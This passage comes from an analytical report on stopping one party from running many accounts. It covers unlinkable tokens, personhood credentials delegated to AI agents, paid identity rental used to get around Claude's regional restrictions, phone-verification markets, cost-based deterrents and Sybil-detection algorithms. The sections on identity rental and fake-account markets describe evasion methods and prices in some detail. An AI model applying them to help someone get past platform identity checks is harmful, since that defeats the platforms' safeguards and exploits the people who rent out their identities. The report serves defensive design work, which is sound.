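3. Her phone removes the disguise. The signatures remain valid, although the issuer has never seen the numbers themselves.
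4. Ana's phone attaches one token to each request. The service checks the signature and refuses any serial number that it has already accepted.

The tokens show the service that each request came from someone entitled to make it, but neither the service nor the issuer can use them to identify which requests were Ana's. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, includes tokens that work this way.

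Another method needs no daily supply of tokens. For each request, the phone computes a tag *F*(*k*, *s*, *d*, *i*), where *d* is the date and *i* is a secret number from 1 to 100, and proves that *i* is in that range. Each number gives a different tag, so the requests look unrelated, but a 101st request would have to reuse a number and therefore repeat a tag. Designers of electronic cash used a similar technique to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A service can also use this method to give each person, say, three accounts that nobody can link to one another.

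Unlinkable tokens can enforce a cap but not a ban. If one request is abusive, the service can't identify the sender's other 99 requests or stop the sender from coming back the next day. People can also sell their tokens, and the service can't tell from the tokens that one buyer is using those of 50 people. Tokens therefore suit frequent and fairly harmless actions, such as loading a page, better than votes or ticket purchases. They also don't hide a user's browser or network address, so a service can still use those to track people.

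### A human behind the agent, and how many agents

World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, issues a proof of personhood called World ID, mainly by scanning people's irises. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that World's AgentKit, a toolkit for developers, lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. AgentKit works with x402, a protocol developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay for access to websites.

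Erik Reppel of Coinbase, who founded x402, said the combination lets platforms "verify there is a real human behind the wallet", according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. But a platform can know that a human is behind every agent without knowing how many agents each human has. If a website gives every agent with a valid delegation its own allowance, Ana gains another allowance each time she delegates her credential to another agent. AgentKit can support a limit per person, but the website has to apply it by counting use under the tag that all of Ana's agents share, so that she gets only one allowance.

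The shared tag can also defeat a trick that Adler and colleagues describe, in which a buyer sends several agents to make low offers, hoping to persuade a seller that an item is worth little. The marketplace can see that the agents have one owner without anyone learning who the owner is. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so their interest in such credentials overlaps with Altman's, although the paper endorses no particular system.

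Personhood credentials are a poor way to limit companies. A firm with 200 employees could ask each of them to delegate a genuine credential to the firm's agents and so collect 200 allowances. To limit the firm, a platform has to know which company operates the agents, and it can't learn that from a credential that reveals only that its holder is a person.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying an agent more closely to its owner. The agent checks its operator's face or other biometric features before it will work. The owner passes a private identity check and registers on a blockchain, then registers each agent under that record. The agent can also prove that it is running the program its owner registered. Because anyone can look up which agents belong to which owner record, a platform could count all the agents under one record toward a single limit. The same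 registry would let rivals and advertisers see all of an owner's agents, though not the owner's name.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype that could verify proofs within milliseconds. That is fast enough to use, but it doesn't show that the system stops one person from obtaining two owner records. The operator may also control the camera used for the biometric check, so a proof that the program ran correctly doesn't show that the picture it received came from a live face.

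*Who is the 'I' in AI?* identifies an agent by its model, its behaviour, its cryptographic keys and the human who delegated authority to it. Of these, only the link to a human can distinguish ten copies owned by one person from ten owned by ten honest people. Keys don't limit how many agents a person has, because agents are so easy to copy, and a model's fingerprint doesn't show who owns each copy. But the design lets humans prove who they are with existing logins, so someone with ten logins may count as ten humans.

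### Renting a person

Identity rental defeats every check in the table, because a real person with genuine documents completes the check for someone else. Technology journalist Francis Cheng reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in late 2026 that resellers pay Indonesians to open Claude accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks for customers in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

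A 24-year-old whom Cheng calls Victoria earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription. Brokers in a group chat supplied the email address and payment card, and she never learned who would use the account. A student named Azwa recruited about 20 people. For each completed job, the worker earned 30,000 rupiah and Azwa earned 20,000. Some cards didn't work, and some devices asked for a face check, which ended the job if the worker failed it.

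Customers pay much more for identity verification than the $1.63 that Azwa's recruits earned. One online shop charged a one-off $20 for it, on top of $80 or $180 a month for the account. The recruits' earnings are about 8% of that $20, although Cheng doesn't show that they worked for the same shop. The cheapest verification on a price-comparison site cost 65 yuan, or about $10.

The trade predates Claude. Cheng cites a 2019 report of an investor in Beijing who paid 600 yuan, about $90, for another person's documents to qualify for a token sale on a cryptocurrency exchange. By late 2024, recruiters were offering Indonesians less than $2 to verify an exchange account. Cheng puts the difference at about 98%, but that compares what a customer paid with what a worker received. The $20 that a customer paid in 2026 is about 78% less than the $90 paid in 2019. One broker told Cheng that his Claude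 orders went mostly to the same people overseas who had done his cryptocurrency checks.

A similar market serves Russian customers, whom Anthropic also excludes. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, describes intermediaries who search building sites for citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan willing to take the identity check. The Russian news site CNews reports a higher price for the same service and cites a Telegram channel as its source. The Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for ready-made accounts in Indonesians' names.

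| What the seller offers | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of an existing account | 1,000–13,000 roubles | Инк. |
| Verification with a migrant worker's documents | 4,000–5,000 roubles | Antipov |
| The same | 5,000–10,000 roubles | CNews |
| Account already verified | 8,000–20,000 roubles | Инк. |
| Account, verification, subscription and a month's support | From 42,000 roubles | Инк. |
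| Account registered by an Indonesian, by subscription level | 350, 1,300 or 2,400 yuan | HK01 |

These are asking prices, and nobody has shown how many accounts the sellers deliver. HK01 notes that researchers at the Indonesian site Siberaman saw such advertisements but couldn't confirm a completed sale. It adds that photographs of recruiters with villagers don't prove one either. Cheng's interviews with paid workers are better evidence that the trade exists. He found no data on how long the accounts last.

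### What rental does to the economics

Attestation is still useful even when people rent out their identities. Without it, one person with a script can open thousands of accounts, whereas a check requires finding a willing person for each account, or for each small batch if the platform allows several per person. At $20 each, Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have cost $30 million. The workers' pay alone, at $1.63 each, would have been more than $2.4 million. Adler and colleagues make a related point about "authentication farms", in which people pass checks on behalf of bots. A farm needs few people if one credential can open any number of accounts, but a limit on each credential forces it to keep finding new people.

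The existence of recruiters also suggests that forgery isn't always easier. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026) reports that suppliers get past identity checks with either AI tools or real people. Sellers would have little reason to advertise 1,500 km motorcycle trips in search of villagers if forgeries were cheap and reliable.

Whether $20 is enough to deter someone depends on what an account is worth to them. It would probably deter someone who wants 1,000 extra votes in an online poll, but it adds little to a subscription costing $180 a month. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company in China, told Cheng that he usually needs the allowance of six or seven top-tier Claude accounts and has lost nearly 20 to bans. For a while he replaced each account he lost, but he now says he might spend the money on Google's Gemini instead.

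Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman describes identity verification as one of several detection systems the company uses, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*.

### Repeated checks, revocation and liability

A platform can repeat the face check after verifying an account. This mainly hurts people who have bought an account outright, because they can't call its original owner back to pass the check. Инк. reports that Anthropic may ask for documents again within weeks, and that some sellers refuse to help when it does. With monthly checks, a buyer who can't pass loses the account within a month.

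Someone who rents an account and stays in touch with its original owner can pay the owner to pass another check. At $20 per check, monthly checks on 50 rented accounts would cost the renter $1,000 a month, and weekly checks about $4,300. Repeated checks also burden honest customers. If 10,000 of them spend two minutes each, one round takes 333 hours of their time, and if the system wrongly rejects 1%, it locks out 100 people. The platform can spare most honest customers by repeating the check only when an account appears to have changed hands or its user requests a much higher limit.

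Revocation makes it harder to reuse a person's credential. Once a service has banned Ana's tag, a broker who rents her credential again can't use it there. Adler and colleagues argue that limiting everyone to one credential also raises the price, because the supply is smaller and an owner gives up more by selling. The argument is weaker for a villager who would never have used Claude. She loses nothing if Claude bans her, and the broker can then rent her neighbour's credential.

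Cancelling the credential everywhere would make people more reluctant to rent it out. But the issuer can't tell from the tag whose credential to cancel, so the system would need a way to trace the tag to its holder, which would weaken the privacy it is meant to provide. Cancellation would also punish some of the poorest people in the trade, who may not have understood what they were lending.

A document check at least gives the platform a name and a face. Investigators can ask that person, unlike an invented customer, who recruited them. Victoria could have led them to a group chat, an email address and a payment card, and the same card might appear on other accounts. But she couldn't have named the customer, and suing someone who earned a dollar would recover very little. Liability would deter more if it fell on the brokers and shops, who know they are selling access under other people's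 names. A personhood credential gives investigators no one to question, because it shows the service only that its holder is a person.

### Who pays for the checks

Document checks create a store of sensitive records that thieves or governments may want. Biometric checks carry the same risk, and people can't change their irises if their scans are stolen. Adler and colleagues note that civil liberties groups object to many biometric systems, that accuracy may differ between demographic groups, and that some governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. People may also speak less freely if they fear that a credential will reveal who they are, even when it can't.

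People who hand over their documents to the rental trade don't know where the copies will end up. Customers also run a risk, because the person who opened an account may still be able to read their correspondence and source code, as Инк. points out.

About 850 million people had no official identity document when Adler and colleagues wrote, and refugees often struggle to obtain or keep one. Even people with genuine documents may be refused access. In a Russian technology blogger's poll, which Инк. calls unrepresentative, 50 of 76 people who had shown Anthropic Russian documents said they lost access, as did 16 of 33 who had shown foreign ones. Anthropic meant to exclude an unknown number of them, but the Russian outlet The Insider also reports a suspension after a passport check in New Zealand, where Claude is available.

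A platform can exclude fewer people by accepting several kinds of attestation, but each additional kind may let an evader open another account. It can instead give unverified customers a small allowance and ask for an attestation only when they want more. It then needs some other way to stop one person from splitting their use across many unverified accounts.

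## Make each new identity cost something

If a platform gives people a small allowance without asking for documents, it can guard against one person opening 1,000 accounts by asking for proof that each one cost something to open. This deters evaders if an account costs them more than it earns before the platform bans it, but the cost must also be low enough for honest users.

| Form of cost | Who bears it | Does it recur? | Can an evader reuse it? |
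|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Everyone who registers, especially owners of slow devices | Only if the platform sets new puzzles | The same computer can solve the next puzzle |
| Registration fee | Everyone who registers | Only if the platform charges it again, for example yearly | No |
| Refundable deposit | Everyone while the platform holds it, then only those it catches | No, once the platform has returned it | Yes, a refund can pay for the next account |
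| Stake that the platform can confiscate | Everyone with an active account, and above all those it catches | Yes, for as long as the account stays active | Only after closing the account |
| Waiting period | Every newcomer | Only after a ban | One wait can serve 1,000 accounts |
| Quota that grows with good conduct | Newcomers who need a lot at once | Only after a ban | Someone can build up accounts and sell them |

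Deposits and stakes cost evaders much more than honest users, but only if the platform catches the evaders. If the platform keeps the money it confiscates, it also has a motive to accuse people.

A waiting period does little to deter anyone who can plan ahead. Google engineer Mike Hearn (2012), in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, wrote that Google treated young accounts more strictly and that sellers therefore tried to charge more for "aged accounts", though he said this didn't work. A quota that grows with good conduct is harder to gain by waiting, but software may be able to produce that conduct quickly. In *Deliberative Curation*, an agent stops being a newcomer once it has enough interactions and a good enough reputation score, regardless of its age.

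### Puzzles that cost computing time

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to perform a calculation. One calculation would hardly bother an ordinary sender, but millions of them would slow a spammer down. This is known as proof of work. Their version needed a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back's Hashcash, which he invented independently in 1997, does without one:

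1. The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and a number.
2. It puts the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
3. If the result doesn't begin with enough zeros, the program changes the number and tries again. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts.
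4. The recipient checks the answer with a single calculation. The address and time in the text prevent the sender from using the answer for another recipient or saving it for later.

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle for each email would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and might do so again if spam became scarcer. At that price, the spammer needs to send 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to prevent this.

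An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which leaves a margin of 33 times average use. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on a slow one, so the margin on slow machines falls to about eight times.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million virus-infected machines. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The margin would then be only a factor of about four.

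Many honest people send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two daily margins would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending some of their email. Spammers' machines run all day, while many people turn theirs on just before they write, so they also tested hourly limits, which would have affected between 5% and 13% of customers.

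Their result applies when everyone must solve a puzzle for every message. Back suggested requiring a puzzle only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the numbers but would bring "lots of complications". Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed giving puzzles only to senders whose messages a filter already suspected. This spares most honest senders, but the scheme then also depends on the filter.

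Puzzles are more tolerable at registration, because people open accounts much less often than they send email. But computing time is too cheap for a puzzle to make an account expensive. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day for computing time, a 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents, and a $20 puzzle would occupy the computer for 20 days.

Some websites now use similar puzzles against crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages for AI companies and others. A visitor's browser must solve a puzzle before the site shows the page. At $1 a day for a computer, a one-second puzzle on every page would add about $12 to the cost of collecting a million pages, or less if one answer opened several pages. That is unlikely to deter a company that wants the text. Crawler traffic may still fall, because simple crawlers can't run the puzzle's code. A drop is therefore weak evidence that the cost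 deterred anyone, and it may not last once the crawlers' owners adapt their software.

### What fake accounts sell for

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so the cost of an account includes the price of a verified number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to receive such a code on a buyer's behalf. The index covers more than 500 platforms and, according to the study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), 197 countries.

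In the year to July 2025, verifying one account with a phone number cost on average $4.93 for a Japanese number, $3.24 for an Australian one, $0.26 for an American one, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Verifying 1,000 accounts would cost $4,930 with Japanese numbers and $100 with British ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

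Prices also differ between platforms. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country another account's phone number comes from, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. By contrast, a Facebook account registered in a country where prices are low can be used in one where they are high.

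List prices understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of number. Vendors can buy virtual numbers cheaply in bulk, but many platforms recognise and block them, while a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a buyer had to pay $0.26 for every attempt, each success would cost $1.24 with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second.

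Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers suspect influence campaigns, although they can't tell from the prices who was buying. They found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Laws can also cut supply. By September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers. Vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

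In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 sellers of phone-verified Google accounts and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month.

During the study, the price fell by 30–40%. Sellers had found that they could get a free internet phone number by solving one CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from programs. They used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, then registered five Google accounts on each. Solving one CAPTCHA produced 25 accounts, and sellers could pay people $0.70 to solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs.

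Google then blocked phone numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It allowed only one account on each of the other internet phone numbers it knew about, and on each number from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level. The timing suggests that these measures worked, though there was no comparison market to rule out other causes. When the team bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the share using the most abused carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%, but sellers had found internet phone services the team hadn't seen before.

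These measures also affected honest users. About 41% of the accounts verified through that carrier were legitimate, so limiting each number to one account did less harm than blocking the carrier.

Some websites publish the messages sent to shared phone numbers, so anyone can read a verification code there without paying for a number. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that the use of such numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018, when it was last measured, to millions. Nearly 80% of the messages in its data contained a one-time code, and the senders included Google, Facebook, banks and governments.

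### Several accounts on one number

A platform can overestimate what evaders pay if it assumes that each account needs its own phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse what happens when several accounts share one. If a SIM card costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, a party that fills its cards pays

*K*/*m* + *c*

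per account instead of *K* + *c*.

They apply this to the prices that Thomas and colleagues found. An honest user can buy a single verification code for 14 cents, plus 0.57 cents for the email address and CAPTCHA. An evader can buy a SIM card for 42 cents and use it for five accounts, which costs about 9 cents per account with the email address and CAPTCHA included. For 60 accounts, the evader pays $5.38 instead of the $8.74 they would pay at the honest user's price.

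Adding one cent to the price of a code would cost the honest user a cent and the evader nothing. Adding one cent to the price of a SIM card would cost the evader 12 cents for all 60 accounts. A limit of three accounts per card works much better because it makes the evader pay the full $8.74 and doesn't affect an honest user who wants one account, although a family of four sharing a number would need a second one. These calculations use old prices, and five accounts per card is only a lower bound on the reuse researchers observed.

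Google's *Verify your account* confirms that the company limits how many accounts each phone number can create. It tells people who reach the limit to use a friend's or relative's number, which helps honest families but also shows how easily someone can borrow a number. A limit on one platform doesn't stop a vendor from using the same SIM card on hundreds of others. According to the Cambridge team, vendors recover the cost of a card by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many other platforms.

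A platform can also make an attack cheaper by relaxing such a limit. Tor carries its traffic through computers called relays, and in 2023 it raised the number it accepts from one internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants to run a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites needs 938 relays. That took 469 addresses under the old limit and takes 118 under the new one. In their model, the change reduces the cost of the attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs relative to running a relay. They don't claim that anyone exploited the change.

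### A fee, a deposit and a growing quota

Suppose a platform is choosing between a $20 registration fee, a $20 deposit that it returns after 90 days, and a quota that starts at 5% of the full amount and grows over 60 days. $20 is also what one shop charged for a rented identity check. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- A party opens 1,000 accounts on the same day, uses their whole quota and stops after 90 days.
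- The platform catches 500 of the accounts, all on day 30, and keeps any deposits on them.
- It also wrongly confiscates 1% of honest users' deposits.
- Tying up money costs everyone 10% a year.
- The quota rises in a straight line and reaches 100% on day 60.
- A day's full quota on one account is worth either $0.25 or $1 to the party.
- Phone verification and labour cost the same under all three designs, so the comparison leaves them out.

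Many platforms probably catch fewer than half of their fake accounts. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test how platforms respond, found that X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions it identified, while other platforms removed few.

Without any charge, 500 accounts run for 30 days and 500 for 90 days, so the party gets 60,000 days of full use. The fee costs it $20,000. The deposit costs it $10,000 on the accounts the platform catches, plus $493 for tying up $20,000 for 90 days. The growing quota costs no money but cuts the party's total to about 35,060 days, because an account caught on day 30 has had the equivalent of only 8.6 days of full use, and one that survives to day 90 has had 61.5.

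| Design | Cost to an honest user | Party's profit at $0.25 a day | Party's profit at $1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | Nothing | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| $20 fee | $20 | −$5,000 | $40,000 |
| $20 deposit | About $0.70 on average | $4,500 | $49,500 |
| Growing quota | Under one day's use for someone who needs a tenth of the quota, 28.5 days' use for someone who needs all of it | $8,800 | $35,100 |
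| Deposit and growing quota | Both of the above | −$1,700 | $24,600 |

If an account is worth $0.25 a day, the fee is the only measure that deters the party on its own, but it costs every honest user $20. Combining the deposit with the growing quota also makes evasion unprofitable, and costs a light user very little. If an account is worth $1 a day, the party makes money under every design. The growing quota then reduces its profit more than the fee does, because the profit lost to the quota rises with the value of an account.

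The results depend heavily on the share of accounts the platform catches. If it catches only 10%, the deposit costs the party about $2,500 instead of $10,500. Even the fee no longer deters it at $0.25 a day, because the surviving accounts earn enough to leave a $1,000 profit.

These measures also weaken with time. If the platform usually takes four months to recognise an evader, it will have returned the deposit a month earlier. The growing quota has much less effect on a party that opens its accounts 60 days before it needs them, unless the quota grows only with use. The slow start matters less the longer an account lasts. If a party's surviving accounts last for a year, the 28.5 days of use that each one loses are less than 8% of the total.

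### Who a price keeps out

The main objection to charging for identities is that a fee stops poor people before it stops a well-funded evader. Victoria, the Indonesian who earned $1 for opening a Claude account, would have to do 20 such jobs to pay a $20 fee, while an evader who makes $1 a day from an account recovers the fee in 20 days. Puzzles have the same problem, because people with old phones wait longest.

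Refunds answer part of the objection. In the example above, they reduce an honest user's average cost from $20 to about $0.70. But the user still has to find $20 and a way to pay it, and must trust the platform to return it. One honest user in 100 still loses the whole deposit, which is a much greater loss to someone poor.

Lower prices in poorer countries would help more people afford an account. But evaders can register there too, as they already do with cheap phone numbers. The discount is harder to abuse if an account works only in the country where its owner registered it, but this makes the account less useful to honest people who travel or work abroad.

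Vouching lets an existing member bring in someone who can't pay. It needs a limit, because false accounts can vouch for more false accounts. Even if each account could vouch for only two newcomers a month, ten false accounts could become 2,430 in five months. The platform can keep vouching from increasing the total quota by having members give newcomers part of their own. It could also put the voucher's deposit at risk, but then people may vouch only for close friends. Either way, a newcomer who can't pay and knows no members still can't join.

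Waivers help those newcomers, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. A school or charity may know its applicants well enough to do so. An online form that asks people whether they can afford $20 will attract evaders, since each false answer saves them $20. Even a careful check doesn't prevent identity rental, because a broker can pay a poor person a dollar or two to apply.

A platform can avoid deciding who can afford the deposit by giving everyone 5% of the quota free and asking for the deposit only from people who want more. Someone with 1,000 free accounts then gets as much as someone with 50 full accounts. That may be acceptable for a request quota, but it would not be for a vote, because people with a twentieth of a vote would have reason to object that others had bought a whole one.

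## Find accounts run by the same party

A small free allowance for unverified accounts is safe only if the platform can detect when one party runs a thousand such accounts. The platform has to infer this from signals, which are features that two accounts have in common and that strangers' accounts seldom share. Every signal also matches some accounts that share the feature for innocent reasons.

### Signals and their innocent causes

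| Group | Signal | What the platform compares | Innocent cause of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Network address | The internet address each account connects from | Colleagues in one office, or customers whom a mobile carrier puts behind one address |
| Infrastructure | Device or browser fingerprint | Details a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and time zone | Identical laptops from a school or employer |
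| Infrastructure | Connection fingerprint | The options a program offers, and their order, when it opens an encrypted connection | Everyone with the same version of an app |
| Infrastructure | Payment card | A code that the payment processor derives from the card number | A family or company card |
| Behaviour | Timing | When the accounts are active | Fans who all arrive when a sale opens |
| Behaviour | Sequence of actions | The order in which they open pages or call functions | People following the same tutorial |
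| Behaviour | Text or prompts | Wording, topics and punctuation | A template that colleagues copy |
| Relations | Payer | Who pays the bills | An employer |
| Relations | Inviter | Who brought the accounts in | A teacher who signs up a class |
| Relations | Follows | Whom the accounts follow or befriend | Fans of one singer |
| Relations | Funder | Where the accounts' money came from | Customers of one cryptocurrency exchange |

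A shared feature is stronger evidence that two accounts are linked when few other accounts have it. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, counted the people who logged in to Facebook from each internet address on one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Sharing one of the busiest addresses is almost no evidence of a link, while two accounts that are alone on an address probably share a home or an owner.

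Infrastructure signals are easy to compare but easy to change, because evaders can rent addresses and get virtual cards. Behaviour is harder to disguise when it is what the evader gets paid for. Cao and colleagues point out that people who buy fake engagement may order a number of "likes" by a certain date, so the accounts all have to act on the same page within a few days. Computers also cost money, so evaders have a reason to run many accounts from the same machines. Relations between accounts can be revealing because somebody has to pay for them all, though the platform may see only the last card in a chain of payments.

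### Scoring a pair of accounts

To combine signals, a platform can estimate how much more often each one matches between accounts of the same party than between unrelated accounts. Suppose it has a million accounts, and 1,000 evaders hold ten each. Each evader's accounts make 45 pairs, so 45,000 pairs belong to the same party. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2). Before the platform looks at any signal, the odds that two random accounts belong to the same party are about 1 to 11 million.

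Each matching signal multiplies those odds. The rates in this table are invented, and each row adds its signal to the ones above it.

| Matching signal | How often it matches for one party's accounts | How often it matches for strangers | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of one party so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Browser fingerprint | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 21% |
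| Hour of registration | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 99% |

The platform then sets a threshold and links every pair that scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false links but misses more real ones, so the right level depends on what the platform will do to linked accounts.

Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent, and they often aren't. Strangers who share an office address may also have identical computers. If one in five pairs of these strangers has the same browser fingerprint, a fingerprint match multiplies the odds by only 2.5, and the final probability falls from 99% to 35%. If people in the office also opened their accounts on the same morning, the probability is lower still. A platform should measure how often a signal matches among strangers who already share the other signals.

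### 500 billion chances to be wrong

Even a tiny error rate produces many false links, because there are so many pairs. If the platform wrongly links one in a billion pairs of unrelated accounts, it makes about 500 false links among a million accounts, involving up to 1,000 honest accounts. If it also finds 80% of the 45,000 true pairs, about 1.4% of its links are false. At an error rate of one in a million, it makes about 500,000 false links, and 93% of its links are false.

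No ordinary test can confirm an error rate of one in a billion. Suppose the platform tests its method on 10,000 pairs of accounts it knows are unrelated and finds no false links. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would produce about 150 million false links across 500 billion pairs.

The platform can make fewer comparisons by checking only pairs of accounts that share something, such as an address. If a million accounts are spread over 10,000 addresses with 100 accounts each, it has only 49.5 million pairs to compare, about a ten-thousandth of all possible pairs. But these include all the colleagues and flatmates who share an address, so the error rate per pair will be higher. The platform will also miss evaders who never use the same address twice.

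### Chains that merge strangers

After linking pairs of accounts, the platform has to group them. The simplest method, single linkage, puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of links connects them. Suppose the platform scores each pair by dividing the number of days both accounts were active by the number of days at least one was, and links pairs that score 0.5 or more. Account A is active from Monday to Wednesday, C from Thursday to Saturday, and B on all six days. A and B were both active on three of the six days, so they score 0.5, as do B and C. A and C were never active on the same day, so they score zero, but single linkage still puts all three accounts in one group.

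Chaining makes each false link more harmful. One wrong link between two groups of 100 accounts merges them into a group of 200. If the error rate is two in a million pairs, each of a million accounts averages about two false links. If those links fall at random, a standard result about random networks implies that about 80% of all accounts end up in a single group.

A stricter method adds an account to a group only if it matches most of the members. That would keep A and C apart, but it would miss an evader who changes cards after every few accounts, since the first accounts would share nothing with the last. The platform can also ignore addresses and cards that very many accounts share, and judge each group as a whole before acting on it. LinkedIn's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) describes an approach that groups accounts by shared characteristics, then classifies each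 cluster as benign or malicious. An office and a bot farm may both form a cluster, but the office's accounts will probably have varied histories.

### Random walks in a network of friends

Like the asymmetric reputation scores described earlier, some methods rely on the difficulty of getting real people to vouch for false accounts. If honest people seldom befriend such accounts, only a few ties, called "attack edges", connect the honest part of the network to the false part.

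A random walk makes use of this shortage. It starts at an account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend. If a network has *n* accounts and *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps from a random honest account crosses into the false part with a probability of at most

*gl* / *n*.

With a million accounts and 100 attack edges, that is at most 0.2% for a 20-step walk and 20% for a 2,000-step walk.

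Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008), in *SybilGuard*, built a defence on such walks that needs no central authority:

1. Each account draws up a fixed random table, which pairs every tie by which a walk can arrive with a different tie by which it leaves.
2. Each account follows these tables to trace one route along each of its ties. In a network of a million, a route is about 2,000 steps long.
3. An existing member accepts a newcomer if enough of the member's routes cross the newcomer's.

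Routes from two honest accounts will very probably cross. A route from a false account can reach the honest part only over an attack edge. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that enter over the same edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. At most about 2,000 different routes can therefore come through each edge, and SybilGuard accepts at most one false account per route, however many accounts the party creates.

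But at 2,000 false accounts per edge, 500 edges would be enough for false accounts to outnumber a million honest users. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) replaced the long routes with many short ones, which are less likely to cross an attack edge. It accepted about ten false accounts per edge, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 ties to honest users to outnumber them.

Both figures come from simulated attacks on an artificial network. The methods also assume that honest networks are "fast mixing", meaning that a short walk can end up almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Other researchers later found that some social networks mix more slowly. In those networks, an honest person in a small, separate community can look much like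 a false account.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilRank, from 2012, is for companies that can see their whole network. It ranks accounts rather than accepting or rejecting them, so that staff can inspect the most suspicious ones first. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues explain it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* with a network in which a single attack edge joins a group of five honest accounts to a group of four false ones. They give 324 points of "trust" to each of two accounts known to be honest. In each round, every account divides all its points equally among its friends.

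| Account | Friends | Start | After one round | After four rounds | After four rounds, per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, given trust | 3 | 324 | 162 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Honest, given trust | 2 | 324 | 108 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Honest | 3 | 0 | 108 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Honest | 2 | 0 | 108 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Honest, with one false friend | 3 | 0 | 162 | 90 | 30.0 |
| False, with one honest friend | 3 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 18.0 |
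| False | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
| False | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
| False | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

After four rounds, the false accounts have only 15% of the points, because all their points have to come through one tie. SybilRank then divides each account's points by its number of friends, so that false accounts gain nothing by befriending one another. Every honest account scores at least 30, and no false account scores more than 18. SybilRank has to stop early, because after more than 50 rounds every account would score about 27.

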